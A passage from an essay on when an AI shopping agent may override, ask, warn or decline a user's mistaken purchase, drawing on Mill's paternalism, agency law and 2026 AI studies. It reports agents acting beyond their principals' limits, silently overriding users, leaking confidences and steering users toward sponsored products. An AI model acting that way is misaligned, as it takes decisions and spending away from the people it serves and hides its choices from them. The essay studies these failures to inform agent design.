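Grossmann traces this distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Economists often use "soft" and "hard" to describe how forceful an intervention is, so a warning or a waiting period is soft and removing an option is hard. Secretly blocking Maya's purchase would be hard in the economists' sense but soft in Feinberg's, because she is wrong about her water. Feinberg's sense is more useful here because the case for overriding her depends on her mistake.

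### The unsafe bridge

The best-known example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he thinks will hold but that officials know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The philosopher Richard Arneson notes that it would have been wrong to stop the man if he had wanted to get wet (cited in Grossmann 2024, *Knowledge and Freedom*).

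But Mill adds that if the bridge is merely dangerous, and might well hold, only the person crossing can judge whether his reason is worth the risk. A doctor hurrying to a patient might sensibly accept a risk that a tourist wouldn't. Mill therefore thinks we should warn the person and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the bridge to explain soft paternalism, which it describes as allowing interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In its version, the man may not understand our warning because he speaks only Japanese. We could hold him back until we found an interpreter, but if he then understood the danger and still wanted to cross, we would have to let him.

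Maya's purchase is closer to Mill's case of a bridge that is dangerous but not certain to cause harm. She has a 95% chance of losing $120 and a 5% chance of gaining $80. Stopping her also carries a 5% chance that she would go on drinking lead, while turning the man back carries no similar risk. Her agent, unlike the stranger at the bridge, can usually send her a message.

### The case for overriding Maya

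The argument from the bridge can be applied to Maya as follows:

1. She gave her instruction in order to have safe water.
2. The belief that led her from that end to the filter is false.
3. Her agent knows that it is false.
4. She would agree to call off the purchase if the agent told her the facts.
5. There is no time to tell her.
6. The agent may therefore leave the filter unbought.

The conclusion also assumes that when we can't ask someone, we may act on what she would agree to. The bridge example makes that plausible, at least when something serious is about to happen. It is harder to say how often all five premises will be true for a shopping agent.

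The first premise is true of Maya, but an agent rarely knows everything a person hopes to achieve with a purchase. Another buyer might share Maya's fear of lead but also have a houseguest who refuses to drink unfiltered water, which could give her a good reason to buy the filter even after reading the letter. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically failed to distinguish cases in which a user's stated preferences determined what to do from cases in which they didn't. An agent built on such a model could take a step that its user never authorized and present it as what she wanted.

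In the second premise, the false belief is Maya's estimate of the odds, since nobody has shown that her water is free of lead. The error also has to be factual. The buyer who accepts the 5% figure but dreads lead far more than Maya does isn't wrong about her water, so refusing her the filter would be hard paternalism.

How sure does the agent have to be? Suppose it thinks the 5% figure may be right, but that Maya may have a reliable test result it hasn't seen, in which case her 90% is right. Leaving the filter unbought saves her $110 if the agent's figure is right and costs her $60 if hers is. If *c* is the agent's confidence in its own figure, overriding her pays on average when

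$110 × *c* > $60 × (1 − *c*), or when *c* is above about 35%.

So if only Maya's average gain mattered, her agent could override her even when it thought she was more likely to be right. That is far too permissive, which is a good reason for the third premise to require knowledge and not just favorable odds. Mill's officials had that knowledge, because they had already established that the bridge was unsafe.

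An agent can also be confident for bad reasons. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language models have hidden preferences for particular sources, which can strongly affect their decisions and sometimes completely override the sources' content. Simple changes to the prompt often failed to correct this. If Maya's agent dismissed a sound test result because it came from an obscure laboratory, the agent might seem just as certain to her as one that had weighed the evidence properly.

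The fourth premise concerns a prediction about Maya. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between judging someone mistaken by a standard internal to her own point of view and by a wholly external one. The premise requires an internal standard, and Maya's case meets it because she values the filter at only $30 when the chance of lead is 5%. But Ben-Moshe's internal standard also includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self, which is riskier for an agent to rely on because it is hard to work out what someone would want on reflection. An agent that imagines a calmer and thriftier Maya could suppose that she would agree to almost anything. Its prediction is more reliable when a single fact would change her mind at once.

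The last premise is usually false. Even if Maya is on a flight and the offer ends in ten minutes, her agent may not have to decide for her. If the seller accepts free returns, the agent can buy the filter and tell her about the letter when she lands. If not, it can wait to buy until it has told her, at the risk of losing a good price. Asking has drawbacks, but they are small for one purchase with $110 at stake.

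Overriding her silently may not save the money. Maya would still think her water contained lead, and when no filter arrived, she might buy the same one from a local shop for $180. She would then be $150 worse off on the evidence, instead of $110. To protect her, the agent has to tell her about the letter, and if it can do that before the purchase, it doesn't need to override her.

The argument does work in a real emergency. Suppose the agent discovers, seconds before sending $2,000, that the seller's account belongs to a known fraudster. Maya wants the goods and wrongly thinks that paying will get them, and there is no time to reach her. The agent should delay the payment until she answers, much as Mill's officer would hold the man back.

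If Maya reads the letter and still wants the filter, the fourth premise is false and only a hard paternalist could defend stopping her. As Arneson summarizes the case for paternalism, if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Liberals reply that allowing such interference does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right to autonomy regardless of its results.

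The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope thinks hard paternalism is justified when seven conditions hold. He responds to several standard objections, including that it starts us down a slippery slope, that outsiders are too distant to judge what is good for someone, and that people develop by making choices. The objection about development has little force in Maya's case, since she would probably never find out that her filter was unnecessary. The objection about distance is more serious. Her agent may have more information about her pipes, but once she has the same facts, it is no better able than she is to judge how much peace of mind is worth to her.

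### Whether being hired gives an agent more licence

Because Maya chose her agent to manage her shopping, the agent seems to have more licence than a stranger to depart from her instructions. If she sends a friend to buy a particular cheese and the friend finds mold on it that shouldn't be there, Maya would expect the friend to come home without it, whereas a stranger who took the same cheese out of her basket would be meddling.

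In other ways the agent has less licence to intervene. It can spend Maya's money only because she authorized it to, and only within the limits of her instruction. She also relies on it. If she has asked for a filter by Friday because guests are coming, an agent that doesn't buy one and doesn't tell her ruins a plan that a stranger couldn't have affected. Maya might not find out for weeks that the agent overrode her, whereas the man at the bridge knows that someone has seized him and can object.

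Being hired probably gives an agent more licence to interpret an instruction and less to contradict it. Maya hadn't thought about mold, so her friend was filling a gap in the instruction. She had thought about lead, and had decided to buy a filter because of it. An agent that refuses because of the letter is replacing her judgment with its own on a question she had already answered. But the agent has a much stronger reason than a stranger would to tell her about the letter.

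### What people do with the power to restrict others

The case for overriding an instruction assumes that whoever overrides it can tell what the principal would want. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied how people use this kind of power. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 people decided which options someone else could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €3 now and €10 later, or €5 now and €1 later. Options that paid more at first always paid less in total.

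The people setting the menus could remove any options as long as they left one. They could also write a message or mark an option as one they advised against, so they could express an opinion without removing anything. Their pay didn't depend on what they removed. In the main rounds, they removed the option with the largest immediate payment in 32.7% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the middle option and 5.1% for the one that paid everything later. About 38% of them never removed anything.

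When people had removed an option from someone else's menu, they judged the smaller menu better for that person 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. But what they removed reflected how they chose for themselves. Among those who restricted others at all, the most patient allowed about €1 less in early payment than the least patient. When they had to pick a single option for the other person, the difference was about €1.60.

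Ambuehl and colleagues call this "ideals-projective" paternalism, because people act as if their own ideals should apply to others. They contrast it with people protecting others from mistakes they make themselves. If that had been the main motive, impatient people who regretted their impatience would have been stricter than patient people, but they weren't. People also didn't seem to be protecting others from the temptation of immediate cash, since restrictions were no less common when every payment came a week later.

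They paid some attention to what others wanted. They were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were happy to be impatient. But they tended to assume that others would choose as they did. On average, they expected their restrictions to affect 9.5% of people, and the actual figure was 5.6%. Even so, among those who imposed restrictions, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people they would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

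None of the recipients was wrong about the payments, and someone who needed €5 that day could have had a good reason to take it. The experiment therefore shows that people also sincerely believe an override is helpful when they are imposing their own values, so that belief is weak evidence that the override corrects an error. It doesn't show that people are bad at correcting factual errors like Maya's. Hired experts may also impose their own values. Ambuehl and colleagues cite research showing that professional advisers steer clients toward the options the advisers choose for themselves.

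### Whether knowing the facts brings more freedom

People interfere less with someone who knows the facts. In the two experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann had people either let someone else choose between a certain €15 and an 80% chance of €20, or impose one of the two. They always knew the odds, but the chooser sometimes did not. In the first experiment, the chooser was shown between 0 and 1,000 sample draws of the lottery, or told the exact odds. The more the chooser knew, the less often people intervened. In the second experiment, with 600 people deciding, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

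When there was an even chance that the chooser would be fully informed or completely uninformed, 31% intervened, which is outside the range of these two rates. Grossmann doesn't have an explanation. Agents will often be similarly unsure what their principals know. Maya's agent, for example, may not know whether she has opened her letter.

When people could tell the chooser the odds, about 80% did. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to tell him if they expected that not knowing would make him more likely to choose the option they favored. Among people who could also impose an option, those who did were about 30 points less likely to inform him. Grossmann estimates that around 3% of people withhold information as part of a strategy of intervening. But a single AI model can act for millions of people, so this tendency would matter more in a model than in one person.

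Grossmann also tested the fourth premise fairly directly by telling some people which option an uninformed chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. On Mill's view, anyone who intervened should have imposed that option. When the intervener and the chooser both preferred the certain €15, the intervener imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the lottery, the intervener imposed it in only 12 of 23. The samples are small, but they suggest that people may hesitate to take a risk on someone's behalf even when they know he would want it and would take it themselves. Grossmann suggests that fear of regret or guilt may play a part.

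People seem to give others more freedom when those others are better informed, but not when they have more time to think. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann describes a game in which a player opens any number of 25 boxes. Each contains $20, except for one that wipes out all the player's winnings. Other people, drawn from a survey of the general population, could cap the number of boxes the player opened. The caps were no looser when the player had a day to think or could revise his decision the next day. Some of these people could also make the player wait a day, but they didn't set looser caps either. So being able to delay someone's decision may not make people less inclined to restrict it.

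These experiments all studied humans. An AI model doesn't have to wait six months for money, so it has no impatience of its own to project onto others. But training can leave a model with something like ideals, and there is some evidence of how models judge people's personal choices.

### AI models as judges of personal choices

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to classify them. It looked for three risks: that the conversation would distort a user's beliefs, that she would leave value judgments to the AI, and that she would let it make decisions that depended on her values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other two appeared in more than 0.01%.

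The rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness involved at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them, without helping them work out what they wanted from the relationship. In the cases about value judgments, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than usual.

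Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 5,600, that the user had acted against their own values after following the AI's guidance. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not go back and tell the AI.

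The users could have ignored the advice, so none of this was overriding. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. But asking an AI for a verdict doesn't give it permission to enforce that verdict. Maya could give that permission in advance by telling her agent never to let her buy a health product that the evidence doesn't support. If the agent then refused to buy the filter, it would be following her instructions, so the refusal wouldn't be paternalism.

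The study gives some reason to distrust a model's prediction that a person would agree with it. Claude sometimes judged a relationship after hearing only one side, and users' approval was not a reliable way to detect the problem. This evidence may have little bearing on purchases, because it is far easier to establish whether a water company has replaced its pipes than whether someone's partner is a narcissist.

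### Autonomy as part of welfare

The objections to overriding Maya might seem to set her freedom against her welfare. On another view, her freedom is part of her welfare. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier writes a person's welfare as

*W*(*x*, *r*, *s*),

where *x* is what she consumes, *r* is her rights to decide things for herself, and *s* is the institutions around her, such as rules on delegation and manipulation. Perrier gives two reasons for including autonomy. How much someone benefits from a product depends partly on whether she chose it freely, with good information and without manipulation. People also value having real choices for their own sake.

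Perrier uses this to revise the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets that meet certain ideal conditions reach an outcome where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In Perrier's version, this outcome is guaranteed only if markets or institutions also take account of every aspect of autonomy that affects people's welfare, and of any gap between an agent's aims and its principal's welfare. Agents could get everyone excellent prices and still leave people worse off than necessary by making too many decisions for them.

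We can add this to Maya's figures. Let *a* be the value to her, in dollars, of making this decision herself. If her agent overrides her and she doesn't buy a filter elsewhere, her welfare changes by

$110 − *a*.

She gains $80 if making the decision herself is worth $30 to her, and loses $40 if it is worth $150. An agent that looked only at the filter and the money would count both cases as a gain of $110.

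One reply is that carrying out a person's mistaken choice does very little for his autonomy. A man who falls through a bridge he thought was safe gains no control over his life by doing so. *Post-AGI Economies* leaves room for this reply because it makes part of a choice's value depend on whether the choice is informed. Maya's choice wasn't informed, so the value of *a* may be low in her case.

This weakens the objection to overriding Maya, but it is a better argument for telling her the facts. She keeps her $140 whether the agent silently doesn't buy the filter or shows her the letter and she calls off the purchase, but she makes the decision herself and learns about her pipes only in the second case.

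If autonomy is one part of welfare, a large enough financial loss would outweigh it, however much Maya values making her own decisions. Her agent could then override her even when she knew all the facts. Many people would reject this, including those who regard autonomy as a right, as in the second liberal argument that Arneson describes. On their view, if Maya reads the letter and still wants the filter, her agent has no right to stop her just because it has calculated that she would be better off without it.

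## When the agent should obey, ask, warn or decline

An agent that has read the water company's letter can silently buy Maya's filter or silently block the purchase, but it can usually also warn her, ask her or openly decline. The options differ in what she learns and in what happens if she doesn't reply.

| Option | What the agent does | If Maya doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Buys the filter without mentioning the letter | She gets the filter |
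| Warn | Tells her about the letter, then buys the filter unless she objects | She gets the filter |
| Ask | Tells her about the letter and waits for her answer | She gets no filter |
| Decline | Tells her that it won't buy the filter, and why | She gets no filter unless she buys it herself |
| Override | Lets the offer lapse without telling her | She gets no filter and may not know it |

If the agent obeys, Maya's decision stands, but she made it without seeing the letter. Asking and warning both give her the letter and leave the decision to her. They differ when the agent can't reach her, because only asking delays the purchase until she replies.

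A warning can come after the purchase if Maya can still return the filter. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that allows this. It requires the agent, for each claim an action relies on, to have seen that the claim is true, had the user settle it, or told her about the doubt while she can still undo the action. Maya's purchase relies on the claim that her water probably contains lead, and the letter is evidence against that. Her agent could therefore ask her first, or buy a returnable filter and tell her about the letter while she can still return it, but it couldn't just obey.

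Many models don't give such warnings reliably. In a test of 13 models, those that had been holding back acted more often when told that an action was reversible. But 11 of the 12 models that acted despite a sign of trouble told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

When an agent declines, a person has a real choice only if she can manage without it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. If he can walk, he can fetch it himself, but otherwise he has to go without. The paper recommends that users be able to overrule a machine's objection. That seems right for the beer and for Maya's filter, but less so for the paper's example of a bot told to send phishing emails, because that refusal protects other people.

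### A model of the choice

Let *m* be the probability, by the agent's estimate, that Maya's belief is mistaken and the 5% figure is right. In that case, buying the filter leaves her $110 worse off. Otherwise she has good evidence that the agent hasn't seen, such as a reliable test result, and buying leaves her $60 better off. On average, obeying her yields

$60 × (1 − *m*) − $110 × *m* = $60 − $170 × *m*.

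Not buying yields $0. If the agent asks, she buys only when her belief is right, so asking yields

$60 × (1 − *m*) − *k*,

where *k* is what the interruption costs her. The results for a $5 interruption are:

| Chance that she is mistaken | Obey | Ask | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$56.60 | +$53.80 | $0 |
| 20% | +$26.00 | +$43.00 | $0 |
| 50% | −$25.00 | +$25.00 | $0 |
| 95% | −$101.50 | −$2.00 | $0 |

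Asking is better than obeying when *m* is above *k*/$110, or about 4.5%, and better than not buying when *m* is below 1 − *k*/$60, or about 92%. If the agent couldn't ask, it should obey when *m* is below the earlier threshold of about 35% and not buy the filter when *m* is above it. Asking is most valuable at that threshold, where obeying and not buying are equally good, and Maya would benefit from it even if it cost her $38.

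At the lower threshold, the agent would ask 21 unnecessary questions for every one that uncovered a mistake. The 22 questions together would cost $110, the same as the one mistake. An agent shouldn't ask about everything, though. If an ordinary purchase has a 1% chance of resting on a mistake of this size, a question saves $1.10 on average and costs $5.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a method for language models. The model estimates how likely each of the user's possible needs is, then calculates how much better it could act if she answered a question. It asks the question if that improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting her. At *m* = 20%, for example, the best choice for Maya's agent without asking is to buy, which is worth $26. With her answer it can get her $48, so the question is worth $22.

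In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping requests with missing details, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. It has an advantage over asking whenever confidence is low because it takes the stakes into account. The agent asks more before a ten-point diagnosis than before a one-point guess about an animal. But it can still ask too much. In one test, with the largest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0.

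### When the assumptions fail

The thresholds assume that Maya responds correctly to the letter. Suppose that when she is mistaken, there is a 30% chance that she ignores it and buys anyway. Asking is then better than not buying only up to an *m* of about 59%, instead of 92%. So the less Maya listens, the stronger the model's case for bypassing her, even though the moral objection to overriding her matters most in those cases. She may also have a good reason to buy the filter after reading the letter, in which case the agent is wrong to count the purchase as a $110 loss.

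She could also trust her agent too much. If there is a 30% chance that she gives up a correct belief when questioned, asking is better than obeying only when *m* is above about 18%. The agent can reduce this risk by showing her the letter and asking whether she has had her water tested, instead of telling her that the filter is a waste of money.

The model also assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that when it puts the chance of a mistake at 95%, she is mistaken about 95% of the time. Suppose she is mistaken in only 60% of such cases. The agent still doesn't buy the filter, and she gains nothing, when asking would have gained her $19 on average. If the agent instead puts the chance at 3% when it is really 30%, it obeys and gains her $9, when asking would have gained her $37. Dong and colleagues found the models they tested reasonably well calibrated about animals and less so about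 diseases, which is worrying because the stakes are higher for diseases.

Maya may also lose the filter to another buyer while she considers the agent's question. With a 50% chance of losing the offer, asking is best only when *m* is between 25% and about 83%. An agent that expects this risk should raise its doubts before it starts bargaining.

The model doesn't separately count any value Maya places on making the decision herself. If that value is more than $5, asking her is better than silently not buying, however sure the agent is that she is mistaken. Even without it, the case for silence is weak, because at *m* = 95% asking costs her an average of $2 and may stop her from buying the same filter elsewhere.

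### Robots that infer what their owners want

Researchers were working on the choice between obeying and disobeying before language models could shop. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot whose owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value to her. If β is small, she nearly always orders the best action, and if it is large, she orders almost at random. The robot doesn't know her preferences, but it can learn about them from her orders. Its advantage over an obedient robot is

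Δ = *E*[*R*(the robot's action) − *R*(the ordered action)],

where *R* is the reward to the owner and *E* an average.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of its owner, which chooses the best action given all her orders so far, never does worse on average than an obedient one, since it can always choose to do what she ordered. It does strictly better unless she always gives the best order. For example, if someone has bought unscented detergent for two years and then orders the scented kind, the robot may reasonably suspect a mistake.

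But she may be buying it for her mother. A robot whose model leaves out something its owner cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. In simulations, leaving out relevant features made the robot too disobedient. Adding irrelevant ones made it more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys, for instance, its owner's first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

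The theorem applies less well to Maya because her mistakes aren't random slips. Her order for a filter fits with a year of buying bottled water, so a robot would have to model her beliefs as well as her preferences to suspect a mistake. The robot in the 2017 paper also can't ask questions, so it has to guess.

Later work also supports caution about reading too much into what people tell a machine. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a robot that assumes people are simply pursuing their goals with one that assumes they are also trying to teach it. If Maya's instruction links to a white filter, the second robot might reject a cheaper gray one, even though she only copied the first link she found. Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching is never better than the reverse mistake, and can be worse. They also tested both robots on the routes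 that 60 people took through a simple computer game with safe and dangerous tiles. Even when people had been told that another person would learn from their route, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds the option of asking for confirmation. In its simplified examples, a robot has a reason to ask only if it expects people to make mistakes.

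### Whether agents notice a false premise

An agent can't ask about a flaw it hasn't noticed. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations of movies, news, local businesses, products and books. Each request had a planted flaw. One request was for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue had no information about type size.

The models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average, and the best model detected 60%. They detected 62.9% of flaws where a request contradicted itself or the information they had, the kind most like Maya's, but only 10% where a request left out necessary information. They raised false alarms on only 0.55% of sound requests. The decision model suggests they could reasonably have asked far more often, at least when a mistake would be serious.

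People can also be wrong about how to solve a problem. In Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues' *XYBench* (2026), someone whose frosting keeps sliding off her cupcakes asks how to thicken it, but it slides because the cupcakes are still warm. Across 8,115 such requests, the strongest models identified the misconception at most 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for human answers on question-and-answer sites. The comparison favors the humans, because the researchers found the questions by looking for threads in which someone had already pointed out such a mistake. But the models could apparently have done better, since they chose an answer that addressed the underlying problem over a literal one up to 84% of the time when offered both. An agent might therefore catch more mistakes if it separately checked whether a purchase would serve the buyer's purpose.

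These two tests look at answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues look at actions. In one of their tasks, a user tells an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows that it contains one item. They focused on 27 earlier models that reliably deleted the folder when it was empty. When it wasn't, these models deleted it in 67% of runs if the user hadn't said it was empty, but in 28% if the user had. The models seem to have treated the user's claim as something to check. So Maya may be safer if she tells her agent why she wants a filter, because that gives it a claim to compare with the letter.

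The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on the false claim. But they could only respond to signs of trouble in their tools' output. In another task, a user asked an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there were two under that name. If the search returned one reservation and showed that there were two, the newest models always stopped. If it returned one with no sign of the other, they canceled it at least 93% of the time.

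Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If an agent can't look up anything that differs between two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks a question. An agent with no access to the water company's records will treat homes with new pipes and homes with old pipes alike. Telling it to be careful will make it ask more often for both kinds of home. Maya's letter is also harder to use than the folder's record, since the agent has to find it among other documents and work out what new pipes imply about lead.

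### Permission to ask, and the duty to

A principal can also decide in advance when her agent should ask. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents keep to such rules in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, sales and the like. The principal sets two thresholds. Someone seeking a refund might let her agent accept $180 or more on its own, require it to ask before accepting between $140 and $180, and forbid it to accept less. In 28% of the situations, the agent also needs permission to share certain documents, and in 30% the principal tightens her limits partway through.

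Liu ran 17 models on 1,435 scenarios each. Depending on the model, the agent accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. After the principal tightened her limits, 13% of the agreements met only the old ones. Overall, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of the principal's limits, permission rules or confidences. Many of these breaches were agents revealing her limit to the other side, so the figure doesn't mean that half the deals were unauthorized. The models were also fairly small, with little or no reasoning enabled, and the leading commercial models may do much better.

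Liu tested one model with a software block that stopped it from taking binding steps without approval. The block prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets. Cautious written instructions also reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. A rule about when to ask therefore seems better suited to software than to a prompt, at least when the rule is as simple as a price range.

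Suppose Maya lets her agent spend up to $100 on its own and tells it to ask about anything between $100 and $200. At $140, the agent has to ask about the filter. If it asks only whether the price is acceptable, she will say yes, because she thinks the filter is worth $200. Her approval helps only if the question includes the fact that would change her mind. The simulated principal in Liu's test approves any offer within her limits and has no false beliefs, so an agent could get a perfect score and still buy Maya the filter without mentioning the letter.

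### Asking too little and asking too much

Users complain about agents that act without asking and about agents that ask unnecessarily. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. The agent had taken a consequential step without asking in 276 of these (4.2%) and had asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%).

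These figures don't show which mistake agents make more often. The posts came largely from programmers, and people are more likely to write about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. But a user notices every unnecessary question and may never learn about a step the agent took without asking her.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 of them rating each kind of failure. The users rated the severity of unnecessary questions at 1.93 out of 5 on average, one of the lowest ratings. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered more serious and harder to notice. This fits the decision model, in which an unnecessary question costs Maya $5 and failing to ask a necessary one can cost her $110.

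Some people mind interruptions much more than that. If Maya would pay $20 to avoid a question, asking is best only when the chance that she is mistaken is between about 18% and 67%. Above 67%, the best choice in the model is not to buy the filter and not to tell her. That is a strange way to treat her, since she only wanted fewer interruptions and hasn't given her agent permission to cancel her purchases. Where returns are free, the agent could buy what she asked for and put its doubts in a weekly message, while she still has time to send things back.

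## What agency law and AI developers' rules require

People have long hired brokers, buyers and assistants to deal for them, so courts have had many chances to decide what a human agent should do with an instruction that looks like a mistake. In the United States, the rules come mostly from state court decisions, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarize the main ones. A Restatement isn't a statute, but courts widely treat this one as an authoritative reference, according to Cheong, Hua and colleagues in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

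### What a human agent has authority to do

Under section 2.02, a human agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct call for or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Her authority depends on how she reasonably understands those words and objectives when she decides how to act. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law textbook, gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country, who can buy gasoline at the principal's expense but not a games console.

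An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, she should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and the facts she has notice of. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands his assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. She probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the matter was urgent and the boss hadn't mentioned cost. If he had set a limit of $100, she might have had to pay the other $50 herself, as a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates.

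Suppose Maya had hired a human shopper, who read the water company's letter before buying the filter. Maya, whose objective is safe water, told the shopper to buy it. The shopper might argue that she no longer has authority to do so. Section 2.01 gives her authority only if she reasonably believes that Maya wishes her to act. Under section 3.09, her authority ends when circumstances should lead her to conclude that Maya "no longer would assent". A letter that arrived after Maya gave the instruction could be such a circumstance.

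The argument has some force, since Maya would call off the purchase if she read the letter. But she hasn't read it, and she still wants the filter. The argument is weaker if the letter arrived before she gave the instruction, because nothing has changed since. Even if the shopper is right, the shopper has only lost permission to buy the filter. A $15 test kit would serve Maya's objective, but she didn't ask for one, and a reasonable shopper who could reach her would ask before spending her money on it.

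### Obeying, being loyal and passing on facts

Section 8.09 requires a human agent to comply with all of the principal's lawful instructions, even foolish ones. Section 8.01 requires her to act loyally "for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job, but loyalty mainly concerns whose interests she serves. Riedl and Desai give the example of a disloyal agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full amount and keeps the difference. If loyalty also allowed agents to ignore any instruction they thought unwise, little would be left of the duty to obey.

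A human agent must also pass on facts that she knows, or has reason to know, the principal would wish to have, a duty Cheong and colleagues find in section 8.11. Maya would wish to know about the letter, so the shopper should tell her about it, before buying the filter if she can. If Maya reads the letter and still wants the filter, the shopper must buy it or resign. Section 3.10 allows her to resign, but only by telling Maya. If she says nothing and lets the offer lapse, she has disobeyed Maya rather than resigned.

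The Restatement lets principals decline some information from their agents. Section 8.06 covers consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from the seller. To get that consent, an agent ordinarily has to disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, but can leave out facts the principal has said she doesn't wish to know. By analogy, Maya could tell her shopper not to send her news about her water. A general request for fewer messages probably wouldn't have the same effect, since someone who dislikes interruptions may still want to hear that she is about to waste $140.

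Under the same section, a human agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each principal so, deal fairly with both, and disclose the facts that would affect their judgment. In Project Deal, copies of the same model often acted for both buyer and seller. It isn't obvious whether two copies should count as one agent under this rule. They have separate instructions and secrets, as two human agents would, but they share their training and probably many blind spots.

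### Whether the duties bind AI agents

These duties don't bind Maya's AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it. As Desai and Riedl point out, software can't consent to a relationship with a human, and penalties don't deter it as they deter people. The company that provides the agent can have duties to Maya, but those duties depend on its contract with her and on other law, such as consumer protection law. Desai and Riedl expect most companies' terms of service to disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly.

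Desai and Riedl still want developers to use agency law as a guide. They treat the law as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to meet those goals. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure of whether an AI agent is acting on someone's behalf.

To show why helpfulness isn't enough, they imagine a user who asks for a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys a suitable one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. It may have chosen the more expensive shop because its developer earns a commission there, or because the shop has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favors that cause. Measured against her $450 limit, the user's surplus is $100, but a loyal agent would have got her a surplus of $150. In the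 animal-cruelty case, nobody is trying to profit at her expense, but the agent is still spending $50 of her money on values she may not share.

Loyalty and disclosure of this kind don't quite cover Maya's letter, because her agent has no conflict of interest and everyone knows whom it is acting for. She needs it to follow the ordinary duty to pass on facts to the principal. Desai and Riedl mention this duty when they describe human agents, but they don't single it out as an addition to training. They do want agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. An explanation that mentioned the letter before the purchase would solve Maya's problem.

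Cheong and colleagues are more skeptical about the comparison with human agents. They argue that each of the main duties presupposes something that AI agents lack:

- Loyalty presupposes that nobody else controls the agent, but a model's trainer, its host and the developer of the app all shape what it does. They cite a study of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
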